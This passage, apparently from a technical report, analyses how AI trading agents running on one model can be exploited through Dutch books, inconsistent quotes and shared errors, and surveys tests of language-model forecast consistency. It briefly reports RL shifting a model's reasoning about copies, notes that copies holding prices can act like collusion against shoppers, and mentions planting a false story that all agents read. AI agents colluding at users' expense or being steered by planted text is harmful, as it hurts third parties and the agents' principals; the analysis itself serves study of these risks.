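Two agents that run on the same model do not necessarily have a common prior. They have one only if the model's answers in different contexts are consistent updates of one set of starting probabilities. If Goldstein is right that answers to separate prompts cannot all be consistent, two copies of a model may disagree in ways that differences in their evidence cannot explain. Models from two different developers might come closer to a common prior than two badly calibrated copies of one model.

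Agents that agree can sometimes be exploited too. In *Agreeing to agree and Dutch books*, Chen, Lehrer and colleagues (2015) ask when agents with different private information can have the same probability for an event E. "Agreeing to agree" is possible for E if some beliefs with a common prior would make it common knowledge that the agents' probabilities for E coincide. They define a Dutch book as a set of contracts on whether E occurs that an outsider makes with the agents after they receive their private information, and that gives the outsider a profit in every state. They prove that if there are finitely many states and no agent can tell from its own information whether E has occurred, the agents can agree to agree about E exactly when no Dutch book exists.

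For example, suppose three agents each see a different economic indicator, and E is the event that most of the indicators are positive. Whatever they see, all three price a contract that pays $1 if E is true at 50 cents. An outsider makes the same agreement with each agent: the agent sells the outsider one contract at 50 cents if its own indicator is positive and buys one if it is negative. The outsider doesn't need to see the indicators. If two are positive, the outsider has bought two contracts and sold one, and E is true, so it makes 50 cents. If two are negative, it has sold two and bought one, and E is false, so it also makes 50 cents. If all three point the same way, it makes $1.50.

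The agents agree perfectly, but no common prior could justify their agreement, because a positive indicator has to be evidence of a positive majority for at least one of them. Identical copies that ignored their own indicators could be exploited in this way. An agent that took its indicator into account would refuse to sell at 50 cents after seeing a positive one.

### The Hats case

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011) address whether copies that use their private information correctly can still lose money for a common owner. In *Bets on Hats*, they tried to show that a group of ideal reasoners could, but they ended up refuting their own argument.

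Three players put on hats in the dark. A fair coin toss for each hat decided whether it is black or white. When the lights come on, each player sees the other two hats but not her own. The players have the same prior, share one pot of money and want only to increase it, but each may bet from the pot independently. Let A be "not all the hats are the same colour". A is true in six of the eight equally likely combinations, so in the dark everyone gives it probability 3/4.

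A bookmaker who knows no more than the players sells them a bet for its fair price of $3. The bet pays $4 if A is true. Once the lights are on, at least one player must see two hats of the same colour. For her, A is true only if her own hat is the other colour, so the probability of A is 1/2 and the bet's fair price is now $2. The bookmaker offers to buy one such bet for $2. If she sells, the payments on the two bets cancel and the bookmaker keeps $1.

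The flaw is in the assumption that she will sell. Suppose Alice sees two matching hats and expects the other players to volunteer whenever they do. The result of the second bet for the pot depends on her choice as follows:

| | Alice volunteers | Alice stays back |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's hat differs (A true) | −$2 | $0 |
| All hats match (A false) | +$2 | +$2, because another player sells |
| Average | $0 | +$1 |

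Each player would do better to stay back, so a plan on which everyone volunteers after seeing matching hats is not an equilibrium. If nobody ever volunteers, no player can improve the average result by changing her own plan. Bovens and Rabinowicz show that this remains true if the others occasionally volunteer by mistake.

The players could also use other stable plans, such as making Alice the only seller and having her sell whenever she sees matching hats. The bookmaker makes $1 when she sells. But half the time she sees two different colours, so A is certainly true and she refuses to sell. The bookmaker then loses $1 on the first bet, which makes the average profit zero.

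*A Dutch book for group decision-making?* (2009), an earlier paper by Rabinowicz and Bovens, shows that a player would also decline if she cared only about her own winnings. If several players volunteer, the bookmaker picks one at random. Alice is the only volunteer when A is true, so she loses $2, but she has only a one-in-three chance of winning $2 when A is false. Volunteering costs her about 67 cents on average. She would break even only at $3, the price the bookmaker charged for the first bet.

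A version of the case without a time gap is closer to a fund running several copies of one model. A fourth player, Diana, has no hat and cannot see the others', so her probability for A stays at 3/4. The bookmaker sells her the $3 bet and at the same moment offers to buy one from the other three for $2. Copies that trade at whatever probability they calculate would lose $1, even though every probability is correct, unless they also consider what it would mean for their own offer to be the one accepted. A shared transaction log would also prevent the loss, since the fund would not sell a bet for $2 after just buying it for $3.

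The players' defence works only if there are several possible sellers. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that if only one agent could accept the second bet, she would have no other volunteers to think about and the Dutch book would work. They use an example that the philosopher David Christensen discussed in 1991, in which a husband and wife share their money but disagree about how likely some event is. A bookmaker can sell a bet on the event to the more confident spouse and buy the same bet from the other for less. X and Y are in the same position when one fund owns them both.

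### Identical agents that fail to coordinate

Identical agents may also lose because of how each reasons about the others' choices. Causal decision theory recommends the action that causes the best results, and treats a distant copy's choice as fixed. Evidential decision theory also counts an agent's choice as evidence of what its copies will choose.

The research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes two market stalls, run by copies of one model, that simultaneously decide whether to hold the standard price or slash it. If both hold, each earns 1 point, and if both slash, each earns 0. If only one slashes, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. A causal reasoner slashes because that earns one more point whatever the other stall does. Two causal reasoners therefore earn nothing, while two evidential reasoners who expect to choose alike hold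 their prices and earn 1 point each.

Shoppers benefit from the price war without tricking anyone, so it is hard to distinguish from ordinary competition. A single owner of both stalls could set both prices. If the stalls have different owners, holding the price works like collusion at the shoppers' expense.

A third party that can run a copy of the agent can design a more hostile offer. Suppose a seller offers an agent one of two closed boxes for $1. The seller has already tried the offer on a copy and put $3 in the box that the copy did not choose, or in one at random if the copy refused both. The agent knows all this. If it reasons causally, it treats the contents as fixed. One box must then have at least a 50% chance of containing $3, so that box seems worth at least $1.50. But if the agent chooses as its copy did, it pays $1 for an empty box. An evidential reasoner would foresee this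 and refuse the offer.

The agent loses on average only if it picks the same box as its copy more than two-thirds of the time. If it chose by a private coin toss, it would match its copy half the time and gain 50 cents on average. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, which might protect them in the same way, although a model can still give the same answer nearly every time.

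The peer-reviewed paper *Extracting money from causal decision theorists* makes a related argument about a single agent. It describes one choice in which following causal decision theory loses money on average and extends this to a series of choices that amounts to a Dutch book.

Whether language models reason causally about their copies may depend on their training. The Kimi experiment used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns higher scores, on 32 prompts like the one about the stalls. Each answer's score was the average number of points it would earn against other answers from the same model. If a share c of those answers cooperate, cooperating earns 2c − 1 points and defecting earns 2c. Defecting always scores one point more, so training favours it, even though the model would do better if all its copies cooperated.

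After this training, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. When asked whether cooperating with a copy in such a game is irrational, it answered yes in 18 of 20 trials, up from none before the training. The researchers stress that they chose a simplified setting so they could observe the effect with few resources, and that developers are unlikely to train commercial models in exactly this way.

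For comparison, they asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which theory they preferred. Both chose functional decision theory in all 100 trials. An agent following this theory chooses as if it were deciding for every copy that reasons as it does, so it would hold its price at the stall and refuse the boxes. A model that gives this answer to a philosophical question might still choose differently when it trades.

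## Theory: profit from agents that make the same mistake

An intermediary cannot profit by trading between the hundred agents in the earlier example, which all pay 70 cents for a contract worth 50, because none of them will sell for less than another will pay. A trader with a better estimate can still expect to profit by selling to all of them, but risks a loss if the event happens.

### Why shared errors do not average out

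A large group can usually forecast better than its members because their errors partly cancel. How far they cancel depends on the error correlation ρ. Suppose that each of N agents has an error that averages zero over many questions and has variance σ², and that any two agents' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the group's average error is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

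[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not contain N. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, call the second term a floor because adding agents cannot bring the variance below it. They apply the formula to trades rather than stated probabilities. They split each agent's trade into two parts, a response to the gap between price and fundamental value and a remainder, and ρ is the correlation between different agents' remainders.

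The same formula gives the effective number of forecasters. An average of M independent forecasters has variance σ²/M. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for M gives

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

which approaches 1/ρ as N grows. In the table below, each agent's error has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, as it would if the right answer were 0.50 and each agent was equally likely to say 0.20 or 0.80. The last two rows use the correlations that Begin and colleagues measured between different models and between copies of one model.

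| Error correlation ρ | Effective number, 10 agents | Effective number, 100 agents | Limit | Standard deviation of the average, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none | 3 points |
| 0.10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 10 points |
| 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 19 points |
| 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 25 points |

Even a small correlation matters in a large group. At ρ = 0.10, a hundred agents are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and a million to about ten.

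The effective number measures only how much the group gains from averaging, so it can fall while the forecasts improve. If a better model cuts σ from 30 points to 20 but raises ρ from 0.40 to 0.68, the limit falls from 2.5 forecasters to 1.5. The standard deviation of a large group's average still falls from 19 points to 16. Ross and colleagues likewise note that the floor rises with capability only if the extra correlation outweighs the smaller errors. A market price also isn't a simple average, because agents trade in sequence and richer ones move the price further. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that the effective number does not follow from the LMSR's pricing formula and treat it as a proxy.

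Ross and colleagues also split the remainder of each trade into three uncorrelated parts: one common to all agents on the same model family, one common to all agents in the same environment, and one specific to the agent. Suppose these account for 28%, 40% and 32% of the variance. Two agents on the same model then have a correlation of 0.68, and two on different models have a correlation of 0.40. Dividing a large population equally between two models halves the variance that comes from the model, so the floor falls from 0.68σ² to 0.54σ². Adding more models cannot lower it below 0.40σ². The split assumes that model families share nothing except the environment. If two developers trained on much of the same text, the resulting errors would be counted in the environmental part, and giving the agents different news feeds would not remove them.

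### One trade against a shared error

Suppose a yes/no market uses the LMSR with b = 100 and opens at 50 cents, and the event's true probability is 0.50. The agents share an error and buy "yes" until it costs 80 cents, which takes 138.6 shares and $91.6. "No" now costs 20 cents. A third party who knows the true probability buys "no" until it is back at 50 cents.

The third party buys 100 × log 4 = 138.6 "no" shares, which raises the price of "no" divided by the price of "yes" from 0.25 to 1. The shares cost 100 × log(0.80/0.50) = $47.0. They pay $138.6 half the time and nothing otherwise, so the third party risks losing the $47.0 but has an expected profit of $69.3 − $47.0 = $22.3.

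| | Agents | Third party | Market maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" happens | +$47.0 | −$47.0 | $0 |
| "No" happens | −$91.6 | +$91.6 | $0 |
| Average | −$22.3 | +$22.3 | $0 |

The agents' expected loss equals the third party's expected gain because the price ends where it began. Hanson (2007) shows in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that the market maker's total payment to traders depends only on the first and last prices. A trader who moves the price of the outcome that occurs from p to p′ earns b log(p′/p), so the payments for a move and its reversal cancel. Without the third party, the agents would still have lost $22.3 on average, but the market maker would have gained it.

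Now suppose the hundred agents make errors of the same size independently, each equally likely to tend toward 0.80 or 0.20, and the price settles at their average estimate. The price will typically end about 3 cents from 50. If "yes" is at 53 cents, a trader can correct the price by buying 12 shares of "no", for an expected profit of 18 cents. The expected profit from the shared error is more than a hundred times as large, although each agent is just as inaccurate in both cases.

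For prices near 50 cents, the expected profit is roughly 2b times the squared distance between the price and the true probability. Over many questions, a trader who always knows the true probability therefore earns an average of about 2b times the variance of the price's error. The variance floor thus sets an approximate minimum for this profit, and adding more agents of the same kind will not eliminate it.

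### What the third party has to know

A trader who knows only that the agents' errors are correlated doesn't know which way to bet. A correlation of 0.68 means the crowd is often far from the truth, but its estimate may be too high on one question and too low on the next. In the example, a trader who guessed wrong and bought "yes" until the price rose from 80 to 90 cents would pay $69 for 81 shares and lose $29 on average.

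The third party's profit also depends on the size of the agents' error. Buying "no" from 20 cents back up to 50 breaks even if the true probability of "yes" is about 0.66. If it is 0.70, the agents' estimate is still too high, but the third party has overcorrected and loses $5.4 on average. It would have made $2.8 on average by stopping when "no" reached 30 cents.

A shared model may make the direction of the agents' error easier to learn. A third party with access to the same model can test it on many past events and look for a consistent bias, such as overrating unlikely outcomes. The events must be later than the model's training data, which may otherwise contain the results. The agents' answers may still differ from the test because of their prompts and the news they read. Access to the model reveals roughly what the agents will pay for a contract, but the third party still needs outcomes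 or better evidence to know what it is worth. Someone who plants a false story where all the agents will read it doesn't need to test for a bias, because they chose the direction of the error.

### What limits the profit

Price impact limits the profit in the example. The third party pays 34 cents a share on average. If it could have bought all 138.6 shares at 20 cents, it would expect to make $41.6 instead of $22.3. The last shares it buys add little profit. If it stopped when "no" reached 40 cents, it would spend only $28.8 and still expect to make $20.3. A market with b = 1,000 would multiply both the profit and the money at risk by ten.

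The third party also needs enough capital to cover a run of losses. If it makes the full trade on two unrelated events, it has a one-in-four chance of losing both times, which costs $94. Over a hundred unrelated events it expects to make $2,231, with a standard deviation of $693, so an overall loss is very unlikely. But agents that overestimate the chance of a rate cut in March may well do the same in May, and the outcomes of these contracts are related, so the third party has fewer independent bets than contracts.

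*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) shows that capital matters even when the final profit is certain. In its example, a futures contract on German government bonds sells for DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt must deposit DM6,500 with the two exchanges. If the Frankfurt price then rises to DM250,000, the trader immediately owes another DM5,000, even though the two prices will eventually converge. A trader who cannot pay has to close the position at a loss. An intermediary trading between two agents that disagree can face the same problem if an exchange demands more money before the contracts settle.

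Professional traders usually manage other people's money, which makes this worse. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, investors don't understand the strategy and judge it by recent returns. If a fund multiplies its assets by x in one period, it starts the next with ax + 1 − a times its original money, where a measures how strongly investors react. At a = 3, a fund that loses 10% has only 70% of its original money left, because its investors withdraw another 20%. The fund therefore has less to invest just when the mispricing, and so the expected profit, has grown.

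In the LMSR example, suppose the third party has bought "no" shares until the price reached 50 cents, and the agents then push the price back down to 20 cents. If the third party's investors demand their money now, selling all 138.6 shares brings in $16.3, a loss of $30.7. If the third party can wait, the shares are still worth $69.3 on average.

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, study the risk that an error persists or grows. Their model has two assets that pay the same dividend forever. The price of one is fixed, while the price of the other depends partly on "noise traders", who misjudge what it will sell for. Rational investors have to sell to the next generation, whose mood they cannot predict, so they don't bet enough to bring the price to its fundamental value. The variance of the price is proportional to the square of the noise traders'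 share of the market, so doubling the share of agents with a common error would quadruple the risk that keeps others from correcting it. De Long and colleagues note that the error has to be common, because if noise traders made unrelated mistakes about many small assets, rational investors could spread their bets and eliminate the mispricing.

Noise traders in this model can earn more on average than rational investors, because they hold more of an asset whose price their own mood swings have depressed. This weakens the old argument, which De Long and colleagues trace to Milton Friedman, that mistaken traders lose their money and disappear. The result does not carry over directly to event contracts, which as a whole pay nothing for bearing risk and have a settlement date. A third party that can hold "no" until settlement doesn't depend on anyone's mood, but someone who trades shares against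 the agents has no such date to wait for. Gromb and Vayanos (2010), in *Limits of Arbitrage*, also list the cost of short selling (borrowing an asset to sell it) as an obstacle to arbitrage, which event contracts avoid because a trader can buy "no" instead.

### Rivals

Several traders may spot the same error. In the LMSR example, their combined profit is at most $22.3 on average. If one trader moves "no" from 20 cents to 40, that trader makes $20.3 of this and leaves $2.0 for whoever finishes the correction. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) finds, in a model of repeated trading, that several traders with the same private information compete aggressively and reveal most of it very quickly, while a single informed trader would use it gradually.

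The competitors can also push the price too far. Suppose two of them each place an order for 138.6 shares of "no" without seeing the other's. The first order moves "no" from 20 cents to 50 and has an expected profit of $22.3. The second moves it from 50 to 80 and has an expected loss of $22.3. If each trader is equally likely to be first, each has an expected profit of zero. They could prevent this by limiting the price they will pay, provided they know the right limit.

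Stein's *Presidential Address* (2009) calls this problem crowding and argues that it is most serious for "unanchored" strategies, in which traders have no independent estimate of value they can use to judge when to stop. *Trading in Crowded Markets* (2025) recounts his example of a change to the MSCI share indices in 2001 and 2002. Arbitrageurs bought the shares whose weights were due to rise and sold those whose weights were due to fall, expecting index funds to follow. CFA Institute's digest of the address, also titled *Presidential Address* (2010), reports that a position taken on the day of the change would have lost more than 6%. Third parties that use a language model to look for other agents' mistakes could crowd in the same way. If they use the same model as those agents, they may also share the error and fail to notice it.

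### Whether errors attract their own correction

The prospect of profit gives people a reason to look for errors, so adding mistaken traders to a market can make its prices more accurate. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, make this argument about a manipulator who wants the price to reach some target for reasons outside the market. In their model, other traders do not know the target, but they allow for its average value, so that average has no effect on the price. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average, because informed traders earn more from trading against the manipulator.

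Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators* explains how this can hold even though manipulation can move a price. If everyone else's trades stay fixed, a manipulator who buys more raises the price. But when others know that manipulators may be present, they trade more and collect more information, which makes prices more accurate on average. The post adds that the theory depends on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee.

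Like the manipulator, agents that share an error trade for reasons unrelated to the contract's value. The argument then depends on whether it is profitable for someone to find out the right price. If the research costs $50 a question, nobody will do it to earn $22.3 in the market with b = 100, but it would be profitable in a market with b = 1,000, where correcting the same error earns $223. The argument also requires other traders to suspect the error. They may easily see why someone would manipulate a price, but when many agents separately arrive at 0.80, that looks like strong evidence for 0.80 to anyone who doesn't know that the agents run on the same model.

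### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture means many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy fields planted with a single crop. The usual worry is about rare shocks. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse even without a shock, and even if it is more accurate than what each member used before.

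In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own interviewers, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Under two conditions, there is an algorithm that each firm is better off using, whatever the other firm does, even though the two firms would hire better people overall if both used interviewers. The first condition is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second choice. The second is that a firm choosing after its rival does better if the rival used a less accurate ranking.

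In a hypothetical example, one of three candidates is good. Interviewers identify the good candidate and rank them first 40% of the time, and otherwise rank all three at random. The algorithm works the same way but identifies the good candidate 55% of the time.

| | Firm 1's chance of hiring the good candidate | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use interviewers | 44% | 88% |
| Only firm 1 uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 91% |
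| Only firm 2 uses the algorithm | 40.5% | 91% |
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% | 85% |

Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does. But once both have switched, each is worse off than at the start, because the second firm no longer has an independent chance to notice a good candidate the first overlooked.

The variance formula gives a similar result for prices, even though a hundred agents can buy the same contract and two firms cannot hire the same person. If a hundred agents with independent errors of 30 points switch to a model with errors of 15 points and a correlation of 0.68, each agent becomes twice as accurate, but the standard deviation of their average error rises from 3 points to 12. Each agent's principal sees only the improvement in that agent's forecasts, so the principal has little reason to avoid the popular model.

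*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on how much total welfare can be lost in a hiring market where firms take advice, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk. It leaves the question open for other models of monoculture. Total welfare also does not measure how much a third party can profit from a mispriced contract, since the agents' losses may only be transfers, which leave total welfare unchanged.

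A shared model thus has different effects on the three faults:

| Fault | Who can profit | Is the profit certain? | Effect of a shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent quotes | Anyone who can trade on all the quotes involved | Yes, if the inconsistency exceeds spreads and fees | May repeat the same inconsistency in every copy |
| Disagreement | An intermediary who can reach both agents | Yes, if the gap exceeds spreads and fees | Tends to narrow the gap, though copies can still differ |
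| Shared error | A trader with a better estimate | No | Keeps errors from averaging out, so the price can end further from the true probability |

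## Tests of the prices that language models quote

Researchers can look for inconsistent quotes without waiting to see whether the events happen. They usually ask a model for the probabilities of logically related events, treat each answer as the price of a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, and calculate how much profit a bookmaker could guarantee at those prices.

### The arbitrage metric

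In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built an automated test of this kind for the models of the time. They took questions from forecasting websites and news articles and used GPT-4o to combine them into sets whose probabilities should obey one of ten logical rules. The simplest rule, negation, requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. Another, for conditional probabilities, requires the chance of A times the chance of B if A happens to equal the chance of both. The researchers asked for each probability in a separate query so that the model could not see its other answers.

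Because a bookmaker's profit at fixed prices grows with the stakes, Paleka and colleagues let the prices move. They imagine a separate LMSR market maker with b = $1 for each question, which opens at the model's probability. Their arbitrage metric V is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee in these markets. If the model gives p to an event and q to its negation,

V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

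For the earlier pair of quotes, 60 cents for "the Federal Reserve cuts" and 50 for "it does not", V is 0.0102, or about 1 cent. In a market with b = 100, the profit would be $1.02. The trader earns it by selling about 20 contracts on each side, which pushes "cuts" down from 60 cents to 55 and "does not" from 50 to 45. The prices then add up to $1, so no sure profit remains.

Small gaps barely raise V. Quotes of 0.50 and 0.51 give a V of only 0.0001, so a model's answers can vary a little without failing. Paleka and colleagues count a set as a failure if V is at least 0.01, which corresponds to giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election. The same gap raises V more when a price is near 0 or 1. Quotes of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss 1 by ten points, but V is 0.057, because the trader can buy a contract for 1 cent that the model's other answer values at 11 cents. The earlier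 example of a conditional bet on a rate cut, with prices of 50, 20 and 60 cents, scores 0.013 and would also fail.

On questions from news articles, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini failed on 43% of the negation pairs, 10% of the pairs in which one event implies another, and 88% of the sets that involved a conditional probability. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed on 52% of the negation pairs. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the figures are not a guide to what agents quote now.

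The researchers also tried to repair GPT-4o-mini's forecasts. For each question, they also asked the model about the negation, then replaced its original answer with the price at which the arbitrage trader would have stopped. This doesn't guarantee consistency, because repairing the negated question means asking about the negation of that question, which is worded differently from the original. So they applied the repair to its own output, up to four times. Failures on negation fell from 43% to 33%, 22%, 11% and finally 9%.

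A bookmaker could have moved to other bets, because after four rounds, failures on the rule for "both A and B" had risen from 20% to 65%, and failures on conditional probabilities from 88% to 96%. The average sure profit over all ten rules rose from 0.030 to 0.046. The forecasts also became less accurate. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, rose from 0.185 to 0.201. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The researchers estimated that repairing all ten rules to the same depth would have cost about $2,500 a question, even with this cheap model.

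Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation test perfectly. It would still lose money on average to anyone who knew more about the event.

### The same claim in other words

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, start from questions in ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasts about future events. One of them is whether a forthcoming *Spider-Man* film will get a rating of 95% or higher on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. From each question they construct related ones and look for violations of three rules. The prices in this table are invented:

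| Rule | Quoted prices | Bookmaker's trades | Sure profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording does not change a price | "95% or higher" 30 cents, "at least 95%" 36 cents | Buy the first, sell the second | 6 cents |
| An event cannot cost more than one that includes it | "95% or higher" 30 cents, "90% or higher" 25 cents | Sell the first, buy the second | 5 cents, or $1.05 if the rating is 90% to 94% |
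| Prices of all the outcomes add up to $1 | "Below 90%" 45 cents, "90% to 94%" 35 cents, "95% or higher" 30 cents | Sell all three | 10 cents |

Filbry and colleagues asked a model the questions in separate chats and then together in one chat. The single chat is the easier test because, as Goldstein explained, the model can read its earlier answers. An agent that opens a new conversation for every order faces the harder test.

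They also tested how models revise probabilities when new evidence arrives. Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule, the formula for such revisions. Reasoning and the ability to run code improved their performance drastically. In one environment, the researchers invented classes of proteins and laboratory tests with known probabilities, so that each revision had a correct answer. Modern reasoning models calculated it exactly. But a trading agent that reads a jobs report has to estimate how likely the report would be if a rate cut were coming. If the agent makes different estimates in two conversations, it will quote different prices even if its arithmetic is correct in both.

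The price that a language model quotes for a claim can change with the claim's format. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) applies the law of one price, the principle that the same asset should cost the same everywhere, to claims phrased as questions, translated into another language or surrounded with irrelevant text. The experiments used small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and treated a model's probability of answering yes as its price. Prices were close to consistent within one format, but a trader could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked by trading across formats or between a claim and its negation. The worst case was a 7-billion-parameter model on facts for which its answers were uncertain.

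Dragonevskiy argues that training a model to predict text causes the inconsistency, and proves it for a simple case. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it. Each author is consistent but favors a different style. If text in style 1 comes from the first author with probability (1 + ρ)/2, and text in style 2 with probability (1 − ρ)/2, a model that predicts the text perfectly will give the claim those same probabilities in each style. At ρ = 0.2, it prices a contract that pays $1 if the claim is true at 60 cents in style 1 and 40 cents in style 2. A third party who sells it the contract in style 1 and buys one back in style 2 makes 20 cents, whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model would not help, because the model already predicts the text as well as possible.

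In the training text, style is evidence of who is writing, so one could object that the model is being perfectly rational. Dragonevskiy accepts this. But a user chooses how to phrase a question, and that choice is no evidence about whether the claim is true. The theorem therefore describes a mismatch between predicting text and answering questions. It covers only the text-prediction stage. Developers usually train their models further before release, which could narrow or widen the gap between the two prices.

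Dragonevskiy also trained a model against a trader that searched for profitable sets of bets. This cut the guaranteed profit from betting on a claim and its negation by a factor of about a hundred, but in half the runs the model ended up giving uninformative answers. Adding a penalty for poor calibration solved that problem. But at 7 billion parameters, the nearly consistent model was also nearly certain about most claims. Such prices can be safe from a Dutch book and still be very profitable for a better-informed trader.

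Negation may also be difficult because of how language models assign probability. Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, point out that a model divides its probability among all possible strings of text. Other strings get some of it, so a sentence and its negation together get less than 1. A model that writes "0.60" when asked for a probability is stating a number rather than assigning that probability to the sentence, so we can't use this argument to predict how far off its stated prices will be.

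Two agents that run on the same model do not necessarily quote the same price for a contract, and differences between their users' prompts may be enough to cause a gap. Suppose one user writes instructions in the style of an investment forum and another writes like a bank analyst. If the first agent prices a contract at 60 cents and the second prices it at 40, the law of one price is violated, and an intermediary can profit by buying from the second agent and selling to the first.

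### Prices before and after new evidence

An agent's price today can also conflict with the prices it expects to quote tomorrow. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calls a model coherent if its current prediction equals the average of its possible later predictions, weighted by the probability it assigns to each piece of new evidence. The paper writes D for the distance between the two, which on a yes/no question is the difference between the current probability and the expected later one.

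Suppose an agent prices a contract on a rate cut at 50 cents. The head of the central bank will give a speech tomorrow, and the agent sees a 25% chance that she will hint at a cut. It will value the contract at $1 if she does and at nothing if she doesn't, so the expected price tomorrow is 25 cents, and D is 0.25. Today, a bookmaker sells the agent the contract for 50 cents and buys from it, for 25 cents, a second contract that pays $1 if she hints at a cut. After the speech, the bookmaker buys back the first contract at the agent's new price.

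| Agent's gains and losses | She hints | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the contract on the cut | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Sells the contract on the hint | +$0.25 | +$0.25 |
| Pays out on the hint | −$1.00 | $0 |
| Sells back the contract on the cut | +$1.00 | $0 |
| Total | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |

Each trade looks fair to the agent at the time. Someone checking the transaction log on the first day would find nothing wrong, because the agent would still gain 75 cents if a cut came without a hint.

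Reason and colleagues prove that, under betting rules that limit the agent's liability, the most a bookmaker can be certain of taking is D/(1 + D) of the agent's starting wealth. For D = 0.25, this is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. In the example, the 1.25 is the amount in dollars that the agent needs to be sure it can pay. Before it sells back the contract on the cut, its worst outcome is a hint with no cut after it, which would cost it 50 cents and $1, less the 25 cents it received. The agent loses 25 cents of that $1.25, so with $100 it could make these trades 80 times and lose $20. Since D cannot exceed 1, the share never exceeds half.

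The experiments in the same work use statistical models that approximate Bayesian updating, not language models, and concern choosing which data to collect rather than trading. In these experiments, the harm from an inconsistent choice depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were. Reason and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Falck and colleagues as evidence that language models also fail to update coherently. D would be hard to measure for a trading agent. The practical measure that Reason and colleagues propose gives only a lower limit on the sure loss, so an agent with a low score isn't necessarily safe.

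### Specialists that each see part of a question

A firm's trading agent may consist of several models that each handle part of a problem. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, gives the example of an agent predicting which sector will produce the largest US stock-market listing by an AI start-up in 2026. The possible answers are infrastructure, model labs, applications and "other". The agent sends each answer to a different specialist model, which sees only a yes/no question about its own sector. Each specialist gives a plausible probability, but the four add up to 2.50. If the agent bought a contract on each answer at those prices, it would pay $2.50 and get back $1.

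Kotawala measures the error as the straight-line distance from the quoted probabilities to the nearest consistent ones. When the probabilities of m outcomes have to add up to 1, this distance is usually the gap between the quoted sum and 1, divided by the square root of m. Here the distance is 1.50/2, or 0.75.

A theorem states when this can happen. Suppose each component's answers are consistent with one another, and the agent copies each answer from the component responsible for it. Then the combined quotes are consistent, whatever the components answer, if and only if no logical constraint links questions that belong to different components. One specialist can safely price a rate cut while another prices a football match. But if one prices a Republican victory and another a Democratic one, each can answer 0.6 without breaking any rule on its own, even though the two prices add up to more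 than 1. The proof of the "only if" part uses the same idea. If a constraint forbids a combination of quotes that the components could each give separately, they might give that combination.

Averaging would avoid the problem, because if every specialist answered every question consistently, the average of their answers would be consistent too. But four specialists would then have to give sixteen answers instead of four, and the questions are divided among them to avoid that extra work.

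The theorem shows only that inconsistent combinations are possible. To find out how common they are, Kotawala put 469 sets of questions to Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 70B, asking each model every question eight times. Of these sets, 402 came from Paleka and colleagues' benchmark and covered negation, "both A and B" and "A or B". The other 67 were Polymarket events with several possible outcomes. Polymarket settled these events after 30 April 2026, so the models could not have seen the results.

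Kotawala first adjusted each model's answers to make them consistent within each set, then simulated an agent by choosing a model at random for each question. Any inconsistency in the agent's answers therefore had to come from mixing different models' answers. Kotawala did this four times for each of the 469 sets, which produced the 1,876 question sets in the results.

The combined quotes were inconsistent in 94% of the sets whose outcomes had to add up to 1, 66% of the negation pairs, 43% of the "A or B" sets and 33% of the "both A and B" sets. This order makes sense because the first two rules require an exact sum, while the others only require a probability to fall within a range. But these percentages include even tiny errors. In half of the 1,770 cases that Kotawala later scored as bets, the distance was at most 0.004, which for a negation pair means that the prices miss $1 by about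 half a cent or less. In the worst quarter, the distance was above 0.154, or at least 22 cents on a negation pair.

#### One model in place of four

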